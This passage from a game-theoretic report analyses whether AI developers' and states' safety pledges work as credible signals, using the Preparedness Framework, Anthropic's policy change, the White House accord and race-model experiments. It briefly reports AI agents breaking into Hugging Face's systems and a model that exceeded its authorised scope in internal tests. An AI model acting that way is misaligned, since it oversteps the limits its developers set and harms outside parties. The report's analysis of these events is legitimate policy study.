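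Fearon and Quek mainly study threats. A government that ties its hands to a threat has trouble backing down, and Fearon found that this raises the risk of war, although it usually serves the government better than sinking costs. When a developer promises to hold back, the same difficulty in backing out reassures its rival. But a developer that cannot withdraw its promise must keep holding back even after its rival cheats, unless the promise makes an exception for cheating.

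### A state that promises not to use its power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply all four kinds of signal to a different promise about AI. They ask how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such AI might give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely across every form of power. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make this possible, but a rival that fears this outcome might attack first.

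Their formal games, adapted from Fearon and from the political scientist Robert Powell, all have the same order of play:

1. Chance makes State A restrained or aggressive, and only A learns which.
2. A chooses the size *m* of its signal.
3. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which ends the game.
4. If B does not attack, A acquires the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

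War reduces each side's payoff by *c*. If A exploits the advantage, B loses *L*, which is larger than *c*. An aggressive A gains *V* from this, and a restrained A gains nothing. (Patell and Guest write *V* and *L* as *V*<sub>D</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub>.) The games differ only in when A loses *m*.

| Signal | A's payoff if B attacks | If an aggressive A exploits | If A holds back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
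| Tied hands | −*c* | *V* − *m* | 0 | Both types hold back if *m* ≥ *V* |
| Sunk costs | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | −*m* | The signal reveals nothing |
| Installment costs | −*c* | *V* − *m* | −*m* | The signal reveals nothing |
| Reducible costs | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | 0 | Both types hold back if *m* ≥ *V* |

If *V* = 10, *c* = 2 and *L* = 20, a restrained A would pay a sunk cost of up to 2 to avoid a war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 12 because it also gains the chance to exploit its advantage. As with the gesture in the first example, the aggressive type would match any sunk cost the restrained type was willing to pay. It would then exploit its advantage anyway, because holding back would not recover the money. Installment costs fail as signals for the same reason.

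Without an informative signal, B relies on its initial beliefs. It refrains from attacking if it thinks the chance of being exploited is at most *c*/*L*, or 10%. So peace is possible even when signals reveal nothing, but not because of anything A has done.

Tied hands and reducible costs work by changing an aggressive A's incentives. If breaking the promise lowers A's payoff by at least 10, A no longer gains from exploiting B. Both types of A then send the signal and hold back. In this pooling equilibrium, B learns nothing about A's motives but no longer needs to know them.

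Patell and Guest also look for a separating equilibrium, in which only a restrained A sends the signal. None exists for any of the four kinds of signal with the payoffs in the table. One becomes possible with tied hands or reducible costs if an aggressive A loses something, *r*, by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B might later build powerful AI of its own. With tied hands, *r* must be at least *c*, and *m* must be at least *V* + *c*, which is 12 in the example. An aggressive A then prefers immediate war to either keeping or breaking the promise. B learns A's type, but war occurs whenever A is aggressive. A penalty that binds both types is better, if A would accept one.

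### When power grows and intentions change

Patell and Guest identify two problems that make such promises hard to believe. The first, the *power shift* problem, is that a signal has to bind a state even after it has powerful AI, when the gains from breaking its word may far exceed any penalty it agreed to earlier. For example, a penalty of 10 that deters a gain of 10 won't deter a gain of 1,000.

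The usual penalties for breaking a promise may also shrink as the state grows stronger. Other countries punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. Its voters may not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary if the country gains by it. Patell and Guest think the state's reputation would still suffer some damage, but that this alone probably wouldn't deter an aggressive government.

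A deposit held by a third party does not rely on reputation, but it has practical problems. A state that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can wait until then to break its promise. A sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to an economy that AI has transformed. An aggressive state might also take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many AI chips in a country it does not control, where it could use them remotely as long as it kept its word. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. The deposit could also grow with the American economy.

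A more drastic option is a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that makes exploitation impossible instead of only discouraging it. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuse to do so whoever asks. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no secret unrestricted systems, and that the restricted ones would not help build an unrestricted successor.

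The second problem is *type shift*. Signalling models usually assume that a player's type stays fixed, but governments change, and so do the aims of people who stay in office. A state may be sincere when it sends its signal and aggressive by the time it has the power to do harm. Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained A turns aggressive with probability *p* after sending its signal. They conclude that B should attack if *pL* exceeds *c*, which in the example means if *p* is above 10%.

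This rule is less general than it looks, because it assumes that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage. Under the tied-hands condition, a penalty of at least *V* deters an aggressive state too, so a change from restrained to aggressive would make no difference. Changing intentions threaten that arrangement only if new leaders value the gains above the penalty, for example at 15 when the penalty is 10. They are a greater danger to a signal that works by revealing the sender's motives, because those motives may have changed by the time they matter. Patell and Guest suggest continued diplomacy as a partial remedy, since it gives rivals fresh evidence of a government's aims.

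### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest concede that none of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But a real rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last only until then. The United States would only need to lower the rival's fear enough to make an attack unattractive.

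For example, suppose B sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that A would be the one to get it, and a 60% chance that A would exploit it. B's overall chance of being exploited is then 15%, and B attacks if that chance is above 10%. Suppose also that B thinks an aggressive A's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. A penalty of 10 would then have a one-in-three chance of deterring an aggressive A. This lowers the chance that A would exploit its advantage from 60% to 40%, and the overall chance to 10%, so B doesn't attack. If B were certain that the advantage was possible and that A would get it, preventing an attack would take a penalty of 25.

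B stays reassured only as long as it has its other doubts. If B came to put each of the first two chances at 90%, then with a penalty of 10 it would put its chance of being exploited at 32%, and it would attack. A state that relies on its rival's doubts therefore has to strengthen its commitments as its AI improves.

A signal can also accidentally remove B's doubts about whether A will obtain an advantage. Patell and Guest propose, among other things, that the United States allow more congressional oversight of secret programmes for weapons derived from AI, but they warn that this could suggest such weapons are on the way. B would then think A less likely to misuse an advantage but more likely to obtain one, and might become more afraid.

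### From promises about power to promises about safety

A promise not to threaten other countries differs from a promise to develop AI safely. A government could test its systems thoroughly and then use them to dominate its rivals, while a developer that doesn't want to dominate anyone could still skip the tests. Evidence that a player will keep one promise is therefore weak evidence that it will keep the other. Restraint could still make the race safer by lowering enmity, since a rival then has less to lose by coming second.

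The finding that sunk costs reveal nothing applies to AI developers only if a reckless developer gains at least as much from its rival's trust as a careful one does. That is true in the first table in this report's opening section. If a rival plays safe instead of cutting corners, the careful firm's payoff rises from 1 to 4, a gain of 3, and the opportunist's rises from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. But suppose the careful firm dreads a disaster so much that mutual safety is worth 7 to it. It then gains 6, and a sunk cost of 5 would separate it from the opportunist, which still gains only 4. This cannot happen in Patell and Guest's games, because a restrained state that is trusted gains only by avoiding a war, which an aggressive state also wants to avoid.

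The finding that a large enough penalty works whatever the sender's motives also applies here, and the penalty may not have to be large. The opportunist gets 5 by cutting corners against a safe rival and 4 by playing safe, so a certain penalty of 1 is enough. But B would almost certainly notice if A exploited its advantage, while a developer can cut corners in secret. If the rival has only a 25% chance of finding out, the penalty has to be 4. Tying one's hands on safety therefore depends on the kinds of verification described in the previous section. If cutting corners could win a permanent lead, the power shift problem also applies in full.

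Type shift applies to companies at least as much as to states. A new chief executive, a change of owner or a shortage of money can make a careful developer reckless, even if it never deceived anyone about its intentions.

The separating equilibrium in Patell and Guest's games is harder to apply to AI companies, because it relies on B's ability to attack before A gains its advantage. A company that distrusts a rival can usually only race harder, which does not stop the rival from finishing first. Also, only one side's motives are hidden in the games, while rival developers are often unsure of each other's.

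Safety spending may reveal little about a developer's motives. Patell and Guest make this point about research into keeping AI systems to their written rules of behaviour. Developers have commercial reasons to do that research, so it shows restraint only to the extent that they do more of it than those reasons alone would justify. Similarly, a rival can learn about a developer's motives from its safety budget only by knowing how much a purely self-interested developer would have spent.

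### Conflict with nothing to hide

Signals that reveal motives can help only if hidden motives are the problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that political scientists had relied too heavily on hidden information to explain war. Such explanations often account poorly for long wars and interpret some historical cases oddly. Even states that know everything relevant about each other can fight if power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount.

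A simple example, which is not Powell's, shows how. Two states share something worth 10 today and 10 tomorrow. B is stronger today and would win 70% of both days' value in a war now. Each side would lose 2 from the fighting, so B expects 12 from war and A expects 4. Tomorrow A will be so strong that B could gain nothing by fighting.

A can offer B everything today, which is worth 10. It can also promise B a share tomorrow, but both know that A will have no reason to keep that promise. B goes to war because war is worth 12 to it. Both would have been better off with a binding agreement that gave B 13 and A 7. They fail to reach one because A cannot commit to it, although neither has misjudged or misled the other.

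Powell finds the same difficulty in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future power. An agreement on AI chips could be a dispute of the last kind, since the side that gives up chips today is less able to defend its share later.

Powell's argument implies that openness might not be enough between two developers. Even if a leading developer published everything it did and convinced its rival that it was careful, the rival might still expect to lose its market, or its say over how people use the technology, once the leader was far enough ahead. The rival would then have a reason to cut corners while it could still catch up. It needs a share that the leader cannot later take away, perhaps under a windfall clause that a court would enforce even against a very powerful company.

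Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state doesn't solve the problem by limiting its own growth, as states sometimes do when they create demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes. In the example, suppose A limited its growth so that B could still win 40% of tomorrow's value in a war. B could then count on 2 tomorrow as well as 10 today, which matches the 12 it expects from fighting. A would keep 8, twice what it would get from a war. A leading AI developer could do something similar by slowing down, provided its rival could verify the slowdown and no third developer took the lead in the meantime.

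Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that the power-shift explanation is incomplete because it leaves out how fighting would solve the problem that caused it. The same question arises in a race to build AI. A developer that cuts corners and overtakes its rival turns the shift in power in its own favour rather than stopping it. The overtaken rival then has the same reasons to fear being shut out and to cut corners.

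## AI companies' safety commitments as signals, 2025 and 2026

A company that promises to develop AI more slowly gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. The promise makes the race safer if they slow down too than if they take that chance.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", which would hit every firm whoever caused it. If one firm can convincingly promise to go slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work.

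An example much simpler than the paper's model shows how this can happen. Each firm devotes a share *v* of its resources to speed and the rest to safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all firms' spending on speed, and the winner's system causes doom with probability *v*. A firm's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if another firm wins safely, and −1 if there is doom. The example ignores any benefit from getting AGI sooner. In equilibrium each of *n* firms chooses *v* = (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1).

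| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of doom | Average payoff from racing | Payoff from dropping out while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |

The paper finds that more firms make the race riskier. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect a net loss, since dropping out would not protect them if a rival caused doom. The paper also finds that giving each firm more resources reduces the risk of doom when the number of firms is below this critical number and increases the risk when it is above.

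If one of two firms can commit itself before the other chooses, the first firm does best by limiting its spending on speed to 12.5%.

| | Firm's speed share | Rival's speed share | Risk of doom | Firm's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rival believes the commitment | 12.5% | 17% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Rival does not believe it | 12.5% | 20% | 17% | 0.17 | 0.32 |
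| Rival believes it, but the firm secretly breaks it | 19% | 17% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

When one firm makes a safety promise, its rival slows down because it needs less speed to keep up, and it can put the resources it saves into safety. The firm gains from the promise only if the rival believes it, but the rival has reason to doubt it because the firm would gain more by secretly breaking it. The rival also gets most of the benefit, so each firm would rather the other made the promise.

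### How far one company's restraint goes

Rivals may respond much less than this. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. The numbers are illustrative. In the starting scenario, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into this research and face a 75% risk of catastrophe.

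| Limit on research | Rivals' research share if one lab accepts it | Risk if one lab accepts it | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the limit that would be best for the three labs jointly. If only one lab adopts it, risk falls by about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule.

Rivals may even speed up in response to a small slowdown. When one lab drops back, each of the others becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to be careful. But with three or more labs, each rival's chance of winning also moves closer to 50%, where a head start makes the most difference, which gives it a reason to speed up. In Gan's model, the rival always slows down when there are only two labs. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize for leading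 is worth more than three times what a lab keeps whether it leads or not. With four labs, the threshold is eight times.

Which company makes the promise may also matter. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), all players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. In that model, a promise from a company that was already careful would change little.

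### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels for the company's models. A model with High capability, such as one that can automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability, which creates a new kind of threat, needs them during development too. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

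The framework also covers what happens if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it can rigorously confirm what the rival has done and three conditions hold:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
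- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to show this

OpenAI justifies the clause on grounds of risk rather than competition, arguing that its own safeguards can do less to reduce a danger that a rival's system has already created. This reasoning works best for misuse, because someone who can get help with a weapon from one unprotected model gains little from a second. It works poorly for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, because each such system is a separate danger. If two careless developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk would be 19%. In such cases, OpenAI could not relax its safeguards under a strict reading of the first condition.

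A reckless company would lose little by publishing the same clause, because it would judge for itself whether the conditions held. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision. An internal safety group advises on the decision but cannot block it, though the board can reverse it. A reckless company would lose more from the duty to share evidence, because outsiders could compare its safeguards with its rival's.

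Rivals can observe compliance only in part. They would learn from a public announcement that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards, but without one they could not tell whether OpenAI had kept the safeguards or had relaxed them and broken its promise to say so. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its rivals, because it can examine their released models more easily than those they use only internally. The clause therefore gives a rival some reason to be careful with its released models, but less with its internal ones.

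Critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

That gap became important in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for its new legal duties but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began a limited release with restrictions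 on the model's cyber abilities. A rival could see the restrictions but could not easily tell whether they were strict enough to justify ending a halt, and OpenAI itself had to define the standard.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training or release of new models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on.

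The old pledge would have been an informative signal if Anthropic had been unable to withdraw it, because a reckless company would have lost a great deal by making the same promise. But Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, and did so when keeping the promise looked likely to hurt the company. Rivals therefore had reason to discount the pledge even before February, and they now have reason to discount similar pledges from other companies. The withdrawal does not show that Anthropic became reckless, because a careful company in an assurance game also stops playing safe once it expects its rivals to cut corners.

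The new condition, a promise to pause only when well ahead, is easier to believe but reveals less about a company's commitment to safety. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, a larger lead makes the leader choose more safety. A self-interested leader would therefore do something close to what the promise requires even without making it.

The condition would also be a weak basis for restraint across the industry. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every company adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause. In a close race, the most dangerous kind in the game-theoretic models, none would. A rival also cannot easily check whether the condition holds, because that depends on a comparison of the companies' internal AI models, which they mostly keep secret, and on what Anthropic considers significant.

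### How a conditional promise protects, and how it unravels

Companies have good reasons to make their safety promises conditional. With the payoffs in this report's first table, a careful firm that promises to play safe unconditionally gets 4 if its rival also plays safe and 0 if the rival cuts corners. If the firm instead promises to play safe only as long as its rival does, and can immediately detect and match any corner-cutting, it gets 4 or 1. Cutting corners from the start earns 3 or 1, so the conditional promise is never worse, however little the firm trusts its rival.

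Making the commitment conditional can also deter the rival from cutting corners. An opportunistic rival would get a payoff of 5 by cutting corners against a firm that always played safe, but only 1 if the firm responded by cutting corners too. Playing safe earns the rival 4, so it does better by playing safe if the chance of being noticed is more than 25%.

Both advantages depend on accurate information. Suppose two firms want to play safe, and each promises to do so as long as the other does. Each quarter, each firm has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has cut corners. If one firm makes this mistake and cuts corners in response, the other sees a real breach and does the same. The chance that both are still playing safe after ten quarters is 36%.

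OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's is meant to prevent a downward spiral. If two firms judge each other correctly, neither can use this condition to justify weaker safeguards than the other's. But if each underestimates the other's safeguards by 20% and sets its own 10% above that estimate, each adjustment puts the firm's safeguards at 88% of its rival's true level. If both start at 100 and take turns adjusting, safeguards fall to about 28 after ten adjustments, and each firm believes throughout that it is the more careful of the two. The duty to share evidence could stop this early if the rival's evidence is just as good.

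Even with perfect information, the condition allows every careful company to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. A company under commercial pressure also has an incentive to look for faults in its rivals that would excuse weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI's clause limits this by requiring rigorous confirmation, but it has no rule for when OpenAI must raise its safeguards again after a rival improves. Without one, several companies could keep weaker safeguards permanently after a temporary lapse by one company.

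### Holding back a model

A company that pauses or delays a release loses something immediately, so pauses and delays may be better evidence of its commitment to safety than policies. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI companies. The report described Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, as a credible signal because the company gave up revenue. It found that OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-4's risks was a less effective signal because the earlier launch of ChatGPT overshadowed it.

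Holding back Claude was also a limited signal. Anthropic did so until another company had released a similar chatbot, so its restraint too depended on rivals, though it had published no such condition.

OpenAI accepted a similar disadvantage in 2026. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, and it later cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its main model, and that new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

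How much a pause reveals about a company depends on what a reckless company would have done in the same position. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and further incidents followed. After such events, even a reckless company might pause to avoid lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is careful, and that after an incident a careful company would pause with probability 90% and a reckless one with probability 60%. The pause would then raise the rival's estimate only to 60%. If there had been no incident, and a careful company would pause with probability 50% and a reckless one with probability 5%, the same pause would raise the estimate to 91%.

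By this reasoning, a pause at Anthropic might be the stronger signal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. But outsiders cannot see why a company delays a training run. It might be short of chips, or its previous model might need more work.

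Commercial motives also make it harder to read the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as a sign of commitment to safety. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding it back meant losing sales, but a company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because many customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

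OpenAI's ongoing spending on monitoring may be harder to dismiss as a signal. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. This installment cost would deter a reckless company if it valued the lost speed more than a careful company does and gained no more than a careful company from its rivals' trust. But rivals cannot see how much computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring, and OpenAI can reduce the amount without telling them.

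OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule for itself and other developers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Such documents would give an outside reviewer something to check. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal it is working towards.

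### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would, on its own, let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. Of the commitments made in 2026, this one is closest to the inspector in the example of a separating signal, because a company that skips tests has more to hide from evaluators. Anthropic also went first, so OpenAI could respond to a public promise instead of guessing what Anthropic would do.

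The signal's strength depends on the evaluator's terms. A reckless company would face a serious threat from an evaluator who chooses what to examine and can publish the findings, but little harm from one who sees only what the company selects and reports only to its management. Rivals would also need to know that the company could not dismiss an evaluator who found problems.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, covers more companies but commits them to less. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan notes that it does not require companies to publish the audit results. A reckless company could sign and give up almost nothing,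 so rivals cannot tell it from a careful one by the signatures alone. The companies signed together, which resembles a pooling equilibrium. Audit findings could later show which companies are careful, but only if rivals learned of the findings.

The accord also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. A lab delays another month only if that lowers the cumulative hazard enough (for small values, this hazard is roughly the probability of a catastrophe). The required reduction is 0.0025 under a common rule on research, but about 0.083 for three racing labs. Almost all of the difference comes from the prize for arriving early, which audits do not change.

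Audits might still make companies devote more of their computing power to safety. If each company raised that share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not react by raising the share of their remaining computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 75%. With 25% devoted to safety and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%.

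Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This conclusion depends partly on the model's structure, in which each lab chooses one research share for the whole race and so can't punish a rival that breaks its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's race, where firms can respond, such a pledge might survive if the danger were great enough and firms discovered breaches quickly.

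### Common limits without a common measure

In November 2026 OpenAI went from making promises about its own conduct to proposing limits for the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested that developers commit not to exceed certain capability limits until monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. Altman backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They argued that common standards would keep careful developers from being put at a competitive disadvantage.

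Such a limit is also a conditional promise, but a better designed one, because every company's restraint would depend on the same test and no company could excuse itself by pointing to a rival that was ahead. InfoCom reports that OpenAI had decided to pause without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, a doubt that a common limit is supposed to remove.

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower score means better predictions. Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published figures for its own progress, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders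 cannot verify them.

A company could therefore exceed the limit without obviously breaching it, by improving its model's reasoning without changing the model's perplexity. OpenAI also did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

Publishing capability figures may also hurt a lab competitively, which would make it a somewhat stronger signal than a statement of principle. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI regards its perplexity results as competitively sensitive. But in the one-off race models, close rivals take more risks when they learn that they are close. A limit that required every lab to publish such figures could therefore increase the danger below the limit while reducing it above. In Gan's model, if labs immediately shared their research findings as well as their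 scores, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of a common rule. Few companies are likely to agree to that, and the findings would also reach foreign rivals.

### Whether calls to slow down serve incumbents

Some critics read these proposals as an attempt by leading companies to protect their position. A large company can bear safety rules with high fixed costs more easily than a new one can. Executives who meet to discuss the pace of research could also reach understandings about prices or products. Gan notes that the accord's provision for regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. If the critics are right, rivals should learn nothing about a company's attitude to safety from its support for common rules, because a reckless incumbent would support them too.

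The Harris School of Public Policy quotes Bueno de Mesquita, who wrote a paper with Dziuda and Polborn, as saying that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company can therefore be sincere in calling for rules while it invests billions in the race. But he does not claim that such firms are public-spirited, and some of the paper's policy results would suit incumbents very well. The three researchers find that consolidation can improve welfare, and Dziuda mentions limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

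It is uncertain whether having fewer competitors is safer. In Polborn's earlier model, adding players reduces recklessness. In Gan's model, going from two labs to three raises the risk from 53% to 75%, assuming that the total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

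The form of a rule determines whether it favours the leading company. If the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival and a rule halves everyone's speed, the rival will need 12 months to reach the leader's current level. If a rule instead caps capability at a fixed level, the leader reaches the cap first and has to wait while the rival catches up. A leader that proposes a cap is offering to give up some of its advantage, so its proposal is better evidence of restraint than support for a general slowdown would be. However, a company that is secretly behind could propose the same cap to stop its rivals at little loss to itself. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures or compare them with other labs', so they can't be sure whether it is ahead or secretly behind.

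Another test is whether companies lobby for rules that would bind them as well as their rivals. By November some had begun to do so. According to InfoCom, Amodei presented proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development a few hours before OpenAI published its proposed limits. A reckless company risks little by lobbying for a law that seems unlikely to pass, but it risks more as the law becomes likely to pass. A company's behaviour in the final negotiations would therefore be better evidence of its motives than its first announcement.

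Motives also matter less if the rules carry penalties large enough to deter any company. The practical task is then to allow agreements on safety while preventing agreements on prices. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that labs coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which qualifying joint ventures and work on standards are not automatically illegal, and officials weigh their effects on competition case by case. Limits on the pace of research might qualify more easily than limits on output, but Gan does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

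## Experiments with people and language models

Several motives can explain why a real company paused or signed a pledge, but in an experiment researchers set the payoffs and see every choice. In two 2026 studies, first people and then language models played a simplified AI race game. The game comes from the 2019 race model of Han and colleagues, in which safe and unsafe development spread as developers copy whoever is doing well.

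### The race game

In each round of the 2019 model, two developers share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays *c* for its precautions, while an unsafe one moves at speed *s* and pays nothing. The table shows a developer's payoff for one round when *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
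| Developer plays unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

A developer earns more in a round by playing unsafe, whatever its rival does, and the first developer to finish also wins a large prize. But a developer can also suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The chance of this grows with the share of rounds it played unsafe, up to a maximum of *r* if it always did.

In any round, others may also discover that a developer is unsafe. That developer then earns nothing for the round, and a safe rival takes the whole market. If the chance of discovery is 50%, an unsafe developer earns an average of 1.2 against a safe rival and 1.5 against an unsafe one, while a safe developer earns 1.8 against an unsafe rival. If the chance is above 58%, a developer earns more in a round by being safe than by being unsafe, whatever the rival does.

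Discovery matters mainly in long races. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000. Over 100 rounds that is 100 per round, so losing a round's market earnings when discovered makes little difference to a developer. Over a million rounds it is only 0.01 per round, and unsafe play spreads only if both discovery and a setback are unlikely.

Each developer in this model follows a fixed strategy, meets rivals at random and sometimes switches to the strategy of a developer earning more. The developers form no beliefs about each other. In a short race, two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn the prize at *s* times the rate but lose it with probability *r*. When *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, they would do better if both were safe.

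The strategy that spreads is the one that earns more on average against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize from a safe rival and nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize from a safe rival and half from an unsafe one, and gets it *s* times as fast, so its average earnings are 3*s*(1 − *r*) times as high. Safe play therefore spreads only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5, the two formulas give the cutoffs of 0.33 and 0.78 from the opening section.

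Developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move do not change this in a short race, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time they respond. With more than two teams, the risk has to be even higher before safe play spreads, because a single unsafe team can win the prize.

Below the lower cutoff, Han and colleagues regard unsafe play as desirable innovation that regulators should leave alone. Their judgement counts only the developers' earnings, not harm to the public, although they checked that the cutoffs for short races still hold if a setback also hurts the other racers.

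### Pledges backed by penalties

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that penalizing all unsafe play can also suppress low-risk unsafe play, which is beneficial in the model. To avoid this, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) lets developers in its model choose, before a race, whether to pledge to play safely. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and only developers that break one face a penalty.

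| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Pledger | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledges, otherwise unsafe |
| Enforcer | Yes | As the pledger, but also punishes a rival that breaks its pledge |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Quiet careful developer | No | Always safe |

Developers do not know in advance which of these types they will meet, though they can learn something from a refusal to pledge. When the risk of a setback is low, open risk-takers prevail because nobody is allowed to punish them. At medium risk, enforcers prevail because they act unsafely towards anyone who refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage. At high risk, developers act safely without any pledge.

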